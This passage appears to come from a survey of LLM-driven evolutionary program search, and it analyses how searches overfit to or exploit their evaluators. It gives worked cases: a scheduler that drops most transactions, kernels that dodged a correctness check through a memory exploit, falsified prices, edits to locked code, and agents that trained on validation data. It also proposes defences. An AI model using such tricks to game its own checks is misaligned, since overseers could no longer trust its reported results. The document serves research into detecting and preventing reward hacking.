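4. The language model writes variations on the winner, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

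The last winner then stays fixed while the control programs evolve. It determines which programs survive, and its measurements go into the prompts. MEMENTO records each program's success rate but does not use it in the search.

Sygkounas and colleagues did use the success rate for the final comparison with two earlier evolutionary methods, Eureka and REvolve, which they adapted to the same tasks. MEMENTO succeeded more often than either, on the original tasks and on new object arrangements and rooms. When they used an evaluator that had not gone through the rounds of voting, the search solved neither task. They also ran the best Tower of Hanoi program on a physical robot arm.

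### Can a generated evaluator drift towards easy scores?

These three systems choose evaluators in different ways, but none keeps whichever one reports the most progress. That rule would select an evaluator that gave every candidate full marks.

| System | What decides which evaluator to use | What decides which candidates survive |
|---|---|---|
| Janus | agreement with the expensive test | the expensive test |
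| DuoArchitect | each agent's own choice | the search set |
| MEMENTO | a vote by language models | the generated evaluator |

In Janus, a surrogate that gives every candidate the same high score rates poorly against the real results, because its scores don't distinguish good candidates from bad ones. If a surrogate overrates a particular kind of program, its rating falls as those programs go through the expensive test and score lower than predicted.

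DuoArchitect's yardsticks drifted towards running faster rather than giving higher scores. Of the 478 pairs in the accuracy table, 385 came from yardsticks with 15 programs or fewer, which did little better than chance. Kon and colleagues limited the drift by returning every agent to the 56-program template at the start of each 24-hour step. Agents could also alter their own simulators, but for the search set every design ran on a clean copy.

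Another partial safeguard is to fix the experiments and generate only the formula that turns their results into a score, as in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026). But the formula may use any one experiment or a combination of them, so it could still leave out the ones candidates do badly on.

MEMENTO has the weakest link to a real measurement. Its evaluator is fixed, so later candidates cannot make it more lenient. But the judges choose the evaluator using only the starting program's behaviour, which puts it in a similar position to the surrogate in the protein example. If the starting program never succeeds, the judges have no recording of a success and must guess how each evaluator would score one. The final success rates suggest that the evaluators were good enough for these two tasks. On a new task, if scores keep rising while the success rates that MEMENTO already records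 do not, the search is probably exploiting an error in the evaluator.

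## Overfitting to the evaluator

*Overfitting to the evaluator* means scoring better on the cases used for selection than on new cases of the same kind. An evaluator that measures the right thing can still mislead a search in this way if it uses too few cases, or cases that are too familiar. Overfitting differs from an evaluator exploit, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without meeting the true goal. A coding agent that overfits may solve 19 of 50 test tasks and fewer of the next 50, but it has still solved those 19. An agent that passes by deleting the tests is exploiting the evaluator, because it gets the score without solving the tasks.

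### The optimiser's curse

Overfitting can arise by luck alone, without any candidate memorising the cases. Suppose candidate i has true quality Q_i, and the evaluator reports

S_i = Q_i + e_i

where the error e_i is zero on average. The score of a candidate chosen in advance is then right on average. But a search chooses the candidate w with the highest score. If b is the candidate with the highest true quality, S_w is at least S_b, so averaging over the errors gives

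E[S_w] ≥ E[S_b] = Q_b ≥ E[Q_w]

The winner's score therefore overstates its quality on average, unless the errors are too small to change the winner. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

Suppose 80 coding agents each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each attempts 50. The standard deviation of one agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent scores is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score would be about 67% on average. The agent with that score would still solve only 50% of new tasks on average.

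| Agents | Tasks each | Standard deviation of one score | Expected top score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.1 points | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 50 | 7.1 points | 67% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 7.1 points | 75% | 50% |
| 80 | 200 | 3.5 points | 59% | 50% |

Going from 80 agents to 5,000 adds only 8 points to the top score, while four times as many tasks halves the bias.

The bias is usually smaller in a real search. Candidates with a common ancestor tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their errors are similar. Candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality and error both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations τ and σ, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is

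average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (score − average)

When τ and σ are equal, half of the winner's lead is due to luck. This formula can correct the reported score, but it doesn't change which candidate ranks first if every candidate was tested the same number of times.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine on new tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best coding agent on Polyglot solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on the full benchmark, it solved 30.7%. The starting agent scored about the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the improvement was 24.0 points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the score on the unused tasks may have been a little lower than 30.7%.

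The optimiser's curse predicts a drop like this, but the drop doesn't prove selection bias. For an agent that solves 30.7% of tasks, the standard error on 50 tasks is 6.5 points, so the gap of 7.3 points is about one standard error. Even an agent chosen in advance would beat its true rate by at least that much about one time in eight.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other settings:

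| Evolved on | Tested with | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first two rows show that the improvements didn't depend on one language model, but they are weaker evidence about overfitting to tasks because the benchmark is the same. The third row is the strongest evidence that much of the gain was real, because an agent evolved without any Polyglot tasks came within two points of the one selected on Polyglot. The gain in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

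In a further experiment, the search used only Polyglot's Python tasks. The resulting agent did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them, and far better than the starting agent.

### Classifiers that monitor Gemini

Google had a similar experience when it used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes flag requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run that started from an existing type, the attention probe, and generated about 2,500 designs. Each design's score combined several error rates on validation data, the examples set aside for comparing designs.

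The best validation error fell sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe much of this drop came from "climbing randomness", because some random starting points for training a probe happen to suit the chosen metric. The final design's improvement on test data was smaller than the search results had suggested. Its weighted test error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the original attention probe.

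The separate error rates were more uneven:

| Type of test case | Error measured | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's final probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless requests | false alarms | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Attacks within very long inputs | missed attacks | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | missed attacks | 35.9% | 32.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed attacks | 2.4% | 11.3% |

The largest improvement was on very long inputs, and the search had used some data of this type. The evolved probe did worse on jailbreaks, which are requests reworded to get past safeguards. The search score could not have revealed this because it left out jailbreaks. This isn't overfitting in the strict sense, since jailbreaks are a different kind of case.

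Kramár and colleagues think the long-input data did not significantly contaminate their results, because the evolved design also performed well on other classification tasks with a different language model. However, it performed almost the same as the attention probe on those tasks, so these results show that the design works elsewhere, but not that it is better than the original.

Kramár and colleagues also trained each type of probe from 100 random starts and kept the probe of each type with the lowest validation loss. Compared with a typical start, this reduced the test loss by 0.003 in the median case. Choosing the best type of probe instead of a simple linear one reduced it by 0.039. A noisy score was good enough to identify large differences between designs, but it was much less useful for choosing among probes of nearly equal quality.

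Kramár and colleagues recommend running AlphaEvolve several times, beginning with a small run, and tracking metrics that the search does not optimise. If those metrics lag behind the score, they advise finding out why before starting a larger run. To reduce noise, they had the evaluator train each design from several random starts. They also tried simulating a simplified search, with invented distributions for improvement and noise, to judge whether more precise measurements would be worth the computing time.

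### Validation and test scores in research agents

AI agents that do machine-learning research usually choose which model to submit by its validation score, while a test set stays hidden. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (October 2026), Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé measured how much performance is lost by choosing this way. They scored the agent by the average percentage of human entries it beat in 29 past competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours per run and the same language model throughout.

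| How the agent searched | Submission with the best validation score | Submission with the best test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Tree search that also tries less explored solutions | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Always refine the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always refine the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

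Independent attempts and the continuous session produced almost equally good best submissions, but selecting by validation score worked much less well among the independent attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that these attempts' scores weren't comparable because each attempt chose its own validation examples, but they did not test this directly. The gaps between the best test score and that of the submission selected by validation also overstate the avoidable loss, because the best test score is partly due to chance.

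Agents that see only scores from a large, fixed validation set seem to overfit little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran Claude-based agents on eight machine-learning tasks. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points when the agents learned only whether each model improved on the best so far. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, a hundred times the number of tasks used to select the Polyglot agent.

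The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The agent had often trained its model on the validation examples. Some of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels, which reward memorising. The experiment therefore shows that severe overfitting is possible, but not how common it is.

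To detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues passed a description of the method, at most 128 tokens long, to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. A description that short can convey a sound method but not the details of particular validation examples. The agent failed to match the validation result at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

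Noise may also explain some earlier reports that agents get worse when they search for longer. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) split the labelled data once, at random. Agents could train on 80% of it, the search used a hidden 10% for scoring, and another hidden 10% was used to make the final choice. On 30 Kaggle competitions, the system beat 71.8% of human entries after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72 hours. When agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, the figures were 56.8% and 56.3%.

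Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they chose the final model using the scoring set or the untouched set. If the search had memorised the scoring set, choosing with the untouched set should have produced clearly better models. They conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused the earlier decline, although they expect true overfitting could still become a problem with more computing power. They changed the splits and the reporting of scores together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

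### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to hold back some cases until the search is over. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing six research agents on 18 tasks. Agents see only validation results during 100 steps, and the benchmark then runs a single test on the program with the best validation result. This test gives an unbiased score for the final program, but it cannot improve the choice of program. If people change the search after seeing the result and test again, the held-out cases become another selection set.

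Holding data back also leaves less for training. Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways to narrow the gap for independent attempts, using 12-hour runs:

| Remedy | Submission with the best validation score | Submission with the best test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A hidden validation set | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
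| A shared starting program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting program gave the smallest gap mainly because the best submissions got worse. The submissions chosen by validation score differed by no more than the uncertainty, so none of these remedies clearly helped.

Some evaluators can generate fresh random cases, which prevents candidates from adapting to a fixed set, but a candidate may then win because it drew easy cases. If two agents each solve half of all tasks and attempt different sets of 50, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. If they attempt the same 50 and their results have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. The evaluator should therefore give every candidate in a comparison the same fresh cases, which means retesting the archived candidates whenever the cases change.

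Another option is to re-score only the finalists. In the example of 80 equal agents, the first round takes 4,000 attempts. Testing the top five on 200 new tasks each takes another 1,000, and the expected top score falls from 67% to about 54%. The remaining 4 points of inflation come from choosing among the five, and testing the winner on another set of new tasks would remove them from the reported score. Re-scoring cannot recover a good agent that was unlucky in the first round, or undo the search's earlier choices of parents.

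In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied three open-source evolutionary systems to ten computer-systems problems. They recommend diverse test cases and feedback detailed enough to guide the generator but not so detailed that it overfits.

Bertran and colleagues took this furthest by returning one bit per submission, indicating only whether the agent's model had beaten the best so far on the validation set. On all eight tasks, agents with this feedback did as well as or slightly better than those given numerical scores.

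Such a restriction also makes it possible to limit the error mathematically. Up to the jth improvement, the agent has learned only when the improvements occurred. The first submission always counts as one, so with at most T submissions the number of possible histories is

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C counts the ways to choose j − 1 submissions from T − 1. Each history leads to one model, so a bound that covers N_j models covers whichever one the agent produces. With n hidden examples and a permitted failure probability of δ_j, the measured accuracy is within

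ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) )

of the true accuracy. Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and seven improvements, with a total failure probability of 5%. For 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, which has nearly 14 million possible histories. For 50 examples, the same formula gives 24 and 47 points, so the guarantee is useless for a set as small as the one that selected the Polyglot agent. It also assumes that the language model did not see the hidden examples during its original training.

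## Programs that exploit flaws in the evaluator

A large hidden test set protects against overfitting, but not against a flaw that works on every test case. An *evaluator exploit*, which researchers also call *reward hacking*, takes advantage of such a flaw. With V for the validity check, S for the score and Q for the true goal, a candidate x is an exploit if there is an honest candidate y with

V(x) = V(y) = 1, S(x) > S(y) and Q(x) < Q(y),

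and x owes its lead to a flaw in V or S, not to luck or familiar test cases. The search then prefers x, although people would prefer y.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that exploits are a frequent problem for users. One user described a program that defined its own list type and redefined its length. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program sets. Exploits remained common even when an AI critic had reviewed the setup for known loopholes.

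### When a higher score can mean a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They work with reinforcement learning, where a policy π is a rule for choosing actions and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Let J₁ be the total under the true reward and J₂ the total under a proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

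J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The inequalities are the same as those for S and Q above, but here they need to hold only for some pair, whether or not a search would find it.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot's reward for cleaning each room may differ from how much the owner values having that room clean.

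| Value to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Reward to the robot | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen alone |

A score can leave something out without becoming hackable if what it leaves out matters little enough compared with what it includes.

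The first row is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which gives a reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. Its expected reward is 0.9, but its expected true value is 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, any two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. The proof relies on expected rewards changing in proportion to probabilities, so it does not carry over directly to a search among programs.

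*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too restrictive, since it condemns nearly every proxy. The paper's alternative starts from a reference policy π_ref and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy π* that maximises it has

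J₁(π*) < J₁(π_ref).

In program search, the starting program would be a natural reference. A score would then count as hackable only if maximising it produced a program worse than the starting one. This definition is closer to what most users worry about, but it misses programs that mildly exploit the evaluator and improve on the starting program, yet displace a better one that uses no exploit.

### Bugs, overfitting and intent

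An exploit may result from a small coding mistake in a program combined with a flaw in the evaluator. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which tokens (short pieces of text) a language model should keep in memory when space is limited. Each program ranked the tokens and should have returned only the top k. In two of four runs, the best program lacked the few characters of code that cut the list to k tokens, so it returned every token. The evaluator did not count the returned tokens, and both programs scored 95.6, the same as a model with no memory limit.

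This was not overfitting, because a program that ignores the memory limit has the same unfair advantage on any text.

Evolutionary algorithms that change candidates at random also produce exploits, because selection keeps whatever scores well. An exploit therefore doesn't require a model that intends to cheat. According to *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), nearly everyone who works with these algorithms has seen this happen. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many examples. In one, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks in the 1990s and rewarded them for moving fast. Some grew into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2002 case in which an evolved circuit was supposed to contain its own oscillator but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

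A language model can write an exploit knowingly, but the score looks the same either way.

### The transaction scheduler

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found an exploit in a widely used test problem about databases. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together. Transactions that need the same data may have to wait for one another, so their order affects the *makespan*, the time it takes to finish them all. Each candidate program puts transactions in order, and its score is

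S = 10⁶ / (1 + makespan).

The evaluator uses three workloads of 100 transactions each. Its validity check tests that no transaction appears twice in the program's list, but not that all 100 appear, so a list with a single transaction passes.

Oved and colleagues ran three open-source search systems on this problem, with 40 seed runs each and 200 proposals per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was the generator throughout. These were the best programs under the official evaluator:

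| Search system | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 10⁶ / 228 = 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 10⁶ / 47 = 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction from each workload and skips the other 99, so it is useless as a scheduler. Its score is nearly five times the legitimate one, which at least invites suspicion. OpenEvolve's program may be more dangerous because its score is 13% above the legitimate one, which could easily pass for a real advance. It completes two workloads but drops about 45 transactions from the third.

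The evaluator draws its workloads at random, so Oved and colleagues re-scored each run's best program to reduce the effect of lucky draws. Re-scoring did not remove the exploits, because skipping transactions saves time on any workload.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the program that schedules three transactions, which is a rate of 5%. If every run has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

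1 − 0.95^k.

The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 5% with one run, 14% with three and 87% with forty. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate per run precisely, and its 95% interval is about 0.6% to 17%. But studies in this field usually report one run, or at most three, so most would probably have missed this exploit. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run many seeds, since a larger search also tests the evaluator.

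### How an exploit spreads through the archive

In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved and colleagues examined the populations that produced the winning programs. In the worst run on the transaction problem, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates in the run had the exploit's score.

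An exploit spreads because the search treats it as its best result. It becomes a parent more often than other programs, and the prompt presents its code to the generator as the one with the highest score. Most edits to it leave the flaw in place. Suppose a system draws parents from its ten best programs with probabilities proportional to 1/rank, as Yuan and colleagues' searches mostly did, and that exploits hold the top places:

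| Exploits among the ten best programs | Chance that the next parent is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 100% |

Each copy that enters the list makes the next one more likely. Once copies fill the list, programs that do not exploit the flaw can no longer become parents in this scheme, because even the best of them scores far lower.

When a run's top-scoring program exploits a flaw in the evaluator, deleting that program afterwards may not make the run usable. Oved and colleagues tried to score each run by its best program that scheduled all 300 transactions. In three runs, the whole upper part of the archive consisted of exploits, so they had to drop those runs from the comparison.

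Archives designed for diversity could slow the spread of an exploit. In a MAP-Elites grid, an exploit replaces only the program in its own cell, though edited copies may land in other cells. FunSearch's islands would contain an exploit at first, but the periodic reset could copy it to the islands with the lowest scores.

The transaction problem was not unusual. Oved and colleagues checked the best program from nearly every run on five problems:

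| Problem | What the evaluator accepts | Runs whose best program had this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | a schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | a plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | a plan that misstates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | a system that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
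| Packing circles | no fault found | 0 of 120 |
| Spreading points in a triangle | no fault found | 0 of 120 |

The misstated prices were the hardest to detect. The simulator calculates a plan's price from connection data that the program submits, not from the real network, so a program can lower the price by changing the data. Running the program again gives the same wrong price, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted data with the real network. The two geometry problems had no exploits because their evaluators check the whole output.

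### Work that the evaluator does not require

Cheng and colleagues found a similar omission when they tried to balance the load of a mixture-of-experts model. Such a language model contains many subnetworks, called experts, spread over several graphics processors. The candidate program decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. Half of the score was the speed of the program, and the other half was

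balance = average load per processor / highest load on any processor.

Suppose three processors handle 900, 500 and 400 tokens. The balance is the average load divided by the highest, so it is 600/900, or 0.67. If a program leaves out most of the work and gives each processor 100 tokens, the balance is a perfect 1. The formula measures how evenly the tokens are spread but not whether all of them are handled. One candidate achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues then added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy.

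Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the generator could rewrite the whole file instead of editing marked parts of it. One program produced this way deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit. The code that needed the variable then raised an error, but the program caught the error and continued without a limit. Another program, which was supposed to find cheap routes for sending data, cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data.

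Restricting the generator's edits to part of a program helps only if the system enforces the restriction. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that OpenEvolve did not stop edits from reaching code outside the block marked as editable. The search later produced a program that gained its score by changing supposedly locked code, and the researchers discarded it.

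An evaluator can also give a program information that makes the task trivial. In the first few runs of Bérczi's search for ranking functions, the functions could read how many new components (called exceptional divisors) the simplification process had created. That number grows as the process continues, so a function that counts down as the number goes up will produce falling ranks whether or not the geometry is getting simpler.

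### Leaky numerical checks

Some mathematical conditions must hold at infinitely many points, but a computer can test only finitely many. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited checks that covered only sample points, including tests of whether a function is positive.

For example, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

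f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.01 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −0.99. Testing twice as many points would catch this function, but not the one with 20π in place of 10π.

Numerical integration has the same weakness, because it estimates the area under a function from its height at a limited number of points. A function with a narrow spike at each of those points can have almost no area but a large estimate. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator integrated it numerically. The runs always ended with a highly irregular function that the evaluator integrated incorrectly and gave an impossibly high score. The researchers knew the score was wrong because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411. Most searches have no such limit to check against.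 On later problems of this type, the researchers used step functions, whose areas a computer can add up directly.

A program can work close to the evaluator's numerical limits without exploiting a flaw. AlphaEvolve's block-stacking program allowed for the evaluator's rounding tolerance, but its stack was stable and had almost the greatest possible overhang.

### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

A correctness check that misses errors is especially harmful when the score is speed, because a program that does less work usually runs faster. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. The company reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside users tested the published kernels and found that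 some of the speed-ups were not real.

Sakana AI then corrected its account, acknowledging that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check, and that there were further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. An evaluator typically computes the right answer with trusted code and compares the kernel's output with it. If, for example, the memory used for the kernel's output still contains that answer from the earlier computation, a kernel that computes nothing will return the right answer almost instantly.

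### Does stronger search make exploits more likely?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The evaluator accepts some exploits that score higher than the best honest candidate.
2. A stronger search is more likely to produce at least one of them.
3. The search keeps whatever scores highest.

If all three hold, the final result is more likely to be an exploit when the search is stronger.

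The third premise describes how these systems work. Whether the first is true depends on the evaluator. It appears to be false for circle packing when the evaluator checks the output completely, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to expect it to be true of most other tasks. People can check only a limited number of things, and after each repair, programs tend to exploit something that is not yet checked.

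The forty runs of the transaction problem support the second premise, since more attempts mean more chances to find a rare exploit. A search can also become more prone to exploits as it progresses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how optimisation moves a model's outputs away from those on which its evaluator is reliable, as happened with the surrogate for fluorescent proteins. Genuine improvements become rarer, too, near the best possible score. Suppose one proposal in 5,000 is an exploit throughout a run, while genuine improvements fall from one in 10 early on to one in 10,000 near the end. The share of new records that are exploits would then rise from almost none to two out of three.

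Skalse and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which researchers deliberately gave reinforcement learning agents imperfect proxy rewards in nine settings, and reward hacking occurred in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose along with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

The second premise is most likely to hold when a stronger search means more proposals from the same model, and is less certain when the model itself improves. A better model may infer from the task description that a scheduler has to schedule everything, and so avoid an exploit that a weaker model would write by accident. It should also make fewer mistakes like the missing characters in the memory programs.

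There is little evidence on whether better models exploit evaluator flaws less often. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs they checked skipped transactions, compared with 3 of 120 for GPT-5 mini. If the two models were equally prone to the exploit, there would still be about a 13% chance that all three cases came from GPT-5 mini. Three of the winning Gemini programs on the data-sending problem did misstate their prices. On the HorizonMath benchmark, one of the eight models produced about a third of the rule-breaking answers, so the choice of model clearly matters, but this doesn't show that better models break the rules less often. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* notes that reward hacking has persisted across generations of models, including the most advanced.

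A larger search can also outweigh the benefit of a generator that writes exploits less often. If a better model cut the chance of an exploit from 5% to 1% per run, but people used it for forty runs instead of three, the chance of at least one exploit would rise from 14% to 33%. If the system trains the generator during the search, giving an exploit a high reward makes the generator more likely to write similar programs, even if it rarely wrote them at first.

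## Making an evaluator harder to exploit

Exploits enter through different parts of an evaluator, so people who run these searches usually combine several defences.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete validity check | output that leaves out required work | faults nobody thought to test for | writing the check |
| Recomputing results from trusted data | false figures supplied by the candidate | errors in the trusted data | more work for the evaluator |
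| Limiting what the generator may edit | changes to the surrounding code | faults inside the editable part | a narrower search |
| Separating the evaluator from the candidate | tampering with tests, answers or scores | flaws in the scoring rule itself | setting up a separate environment |
| Inspection by a second model | suspicious code that passes the tests | exploits the model doesn't recognise | model calls and false alarms |
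| Checking the finalists again | exploits among the final results | harm done earlier in the search | a few extra runs |

### Checking the whole output

The transaction scheduler's validity check accepted schedules that left transactions out. A complete check confirms that every transaction in the workload appears exactly once. For 100 transactions, the sorted schedule must be 0, 1, 2, …, 99. This takes one line of code and almost no computing time.

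Oved and colleagues applied this rule to the programs their three search systems had already produced. They compared each system's best program with the best of many that the same language model had written independently, using the same number of tokens.

| Search system | Score relative to independent programs, official check | With every transaction required |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
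| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The last-place system moves to first, and the other two tie for second. The three corrected figures have overlapping 95% intervals, so they no longer give clear evidence that any system is better than the others.

The search for programs that manage a language model's memory needed a similar check, on the number of tokens each program keeps. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the researchers repaired the two programs that had scored 95.6 by keeping everything. The repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a somewhat harder setting, which suggests that the exploit had given the same score to a fairly good program and a very poor one.

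An evaluator can't test a program on every possible input, but it can vary the kind of input. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, in which one task was to replace every negative number in a list with zero. The benchmark drew its test numbers from between 0 and 1, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. They added tests with the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The −1 test exposes the shortcut because its inputs are negative.

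Some faults survived all four tests. In one task, a program had to combine each of about a billion numbers in a grid with a target value for its column, then average the results. One program used the target for the row instead. With random inputs the two averages are almost equal, so the error stayed within the permitted tolerance.

### Recomputing results from trusted data

In Cloudcast, the problem of sending data between clouds, some programs lowered the reported cost of their plans by supplying false connection data. For example, if a connection costs $0.09 per gigabyte but the program lists it at $0.01, the simulator would report $1 for sending 100 gigabytes instead of the actual $9.

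The evaluator can prevent this by accepting only the program's decisions, in this case which connections to use, and looking up the prices in its own copy of the network. The circle-packing evaluator does this when it accepts only the centres and calculates the radius itself.

EvoX's best result on Cloudcast came from a program with false prices. When Oved and colleagues excluded that program, EvoX's score relative to independent programs fell from 1.08 to 1.05. A gain of 0.03 looks like ordinary progress, so nobody would have questioned it from the score alone.

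Recomputing prices doesn't replace checking that a plan delivers all its data, because a plan that sends no data has a correct price of zero. The delivery check isn't enough on its own either, since the plans with false prices delivered everything they should.

The trusted data can also be misleading. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined scores a program by comparing its speed with a standard library's. The library's time was measured accurately, but with a widely available fast mode of the hardware switched off. When Zhang and colleagues switched that mode on and added the new tests, the average speed-up of the best model's programs fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average they were slower than the library.

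### Limiting what the generator may edit

Cheng and colleagues advise starting with edits to marked parts of the file, because whole-file rewrites led to more and subtler exploits. They would allow full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs, and only after removing any code that doesn't need to change from the file. The program that deleted its processor's memory limit could not have done so if the limit had been outside the marked part. They give examples rather than rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

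The software has to enforce the restriction on edits. In the memory-management search, OpenEvolve neither enforced the markers nor mentioned them in its standard prompt. By iteration 1,073 of one run, the search had found a program that scored 90.7 using the same three signals as the researchers' best design. At iteration 1,264, the exploit that changed locked code scored 95.6 and replaced it. The researchers estimate that about ten lines of code would be enough to reject edits outside the markers, and they would also tell the generator about the rule.

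Restricting which code can be edited can't prevent exploits in the code that has to be editable. The scheduler decides the order of transactions, so a program can leave out 297 of them without changing any other code. The restriction also rules out legitimate improvements that need changes elsewhere.

### Separating the evaluator from the candidate

If a candidate runs in the same process as the evaluator, it may be able to change objects that the evaluator uses, as the AlphaEvolve program did when it redefined the length of a list. A safer evaluator runs the candidate in a separate process, accepts only plain text or numbers from it, builds its own list from that output, and counts the items itself.

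The generator needs similar limits if it is an agent that can run commands and open files. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve the software around an AI agent, lets the model read validation scores and expected answers but write only to its own files. A separate program holds the scoring code, task definitions and count of attempts.

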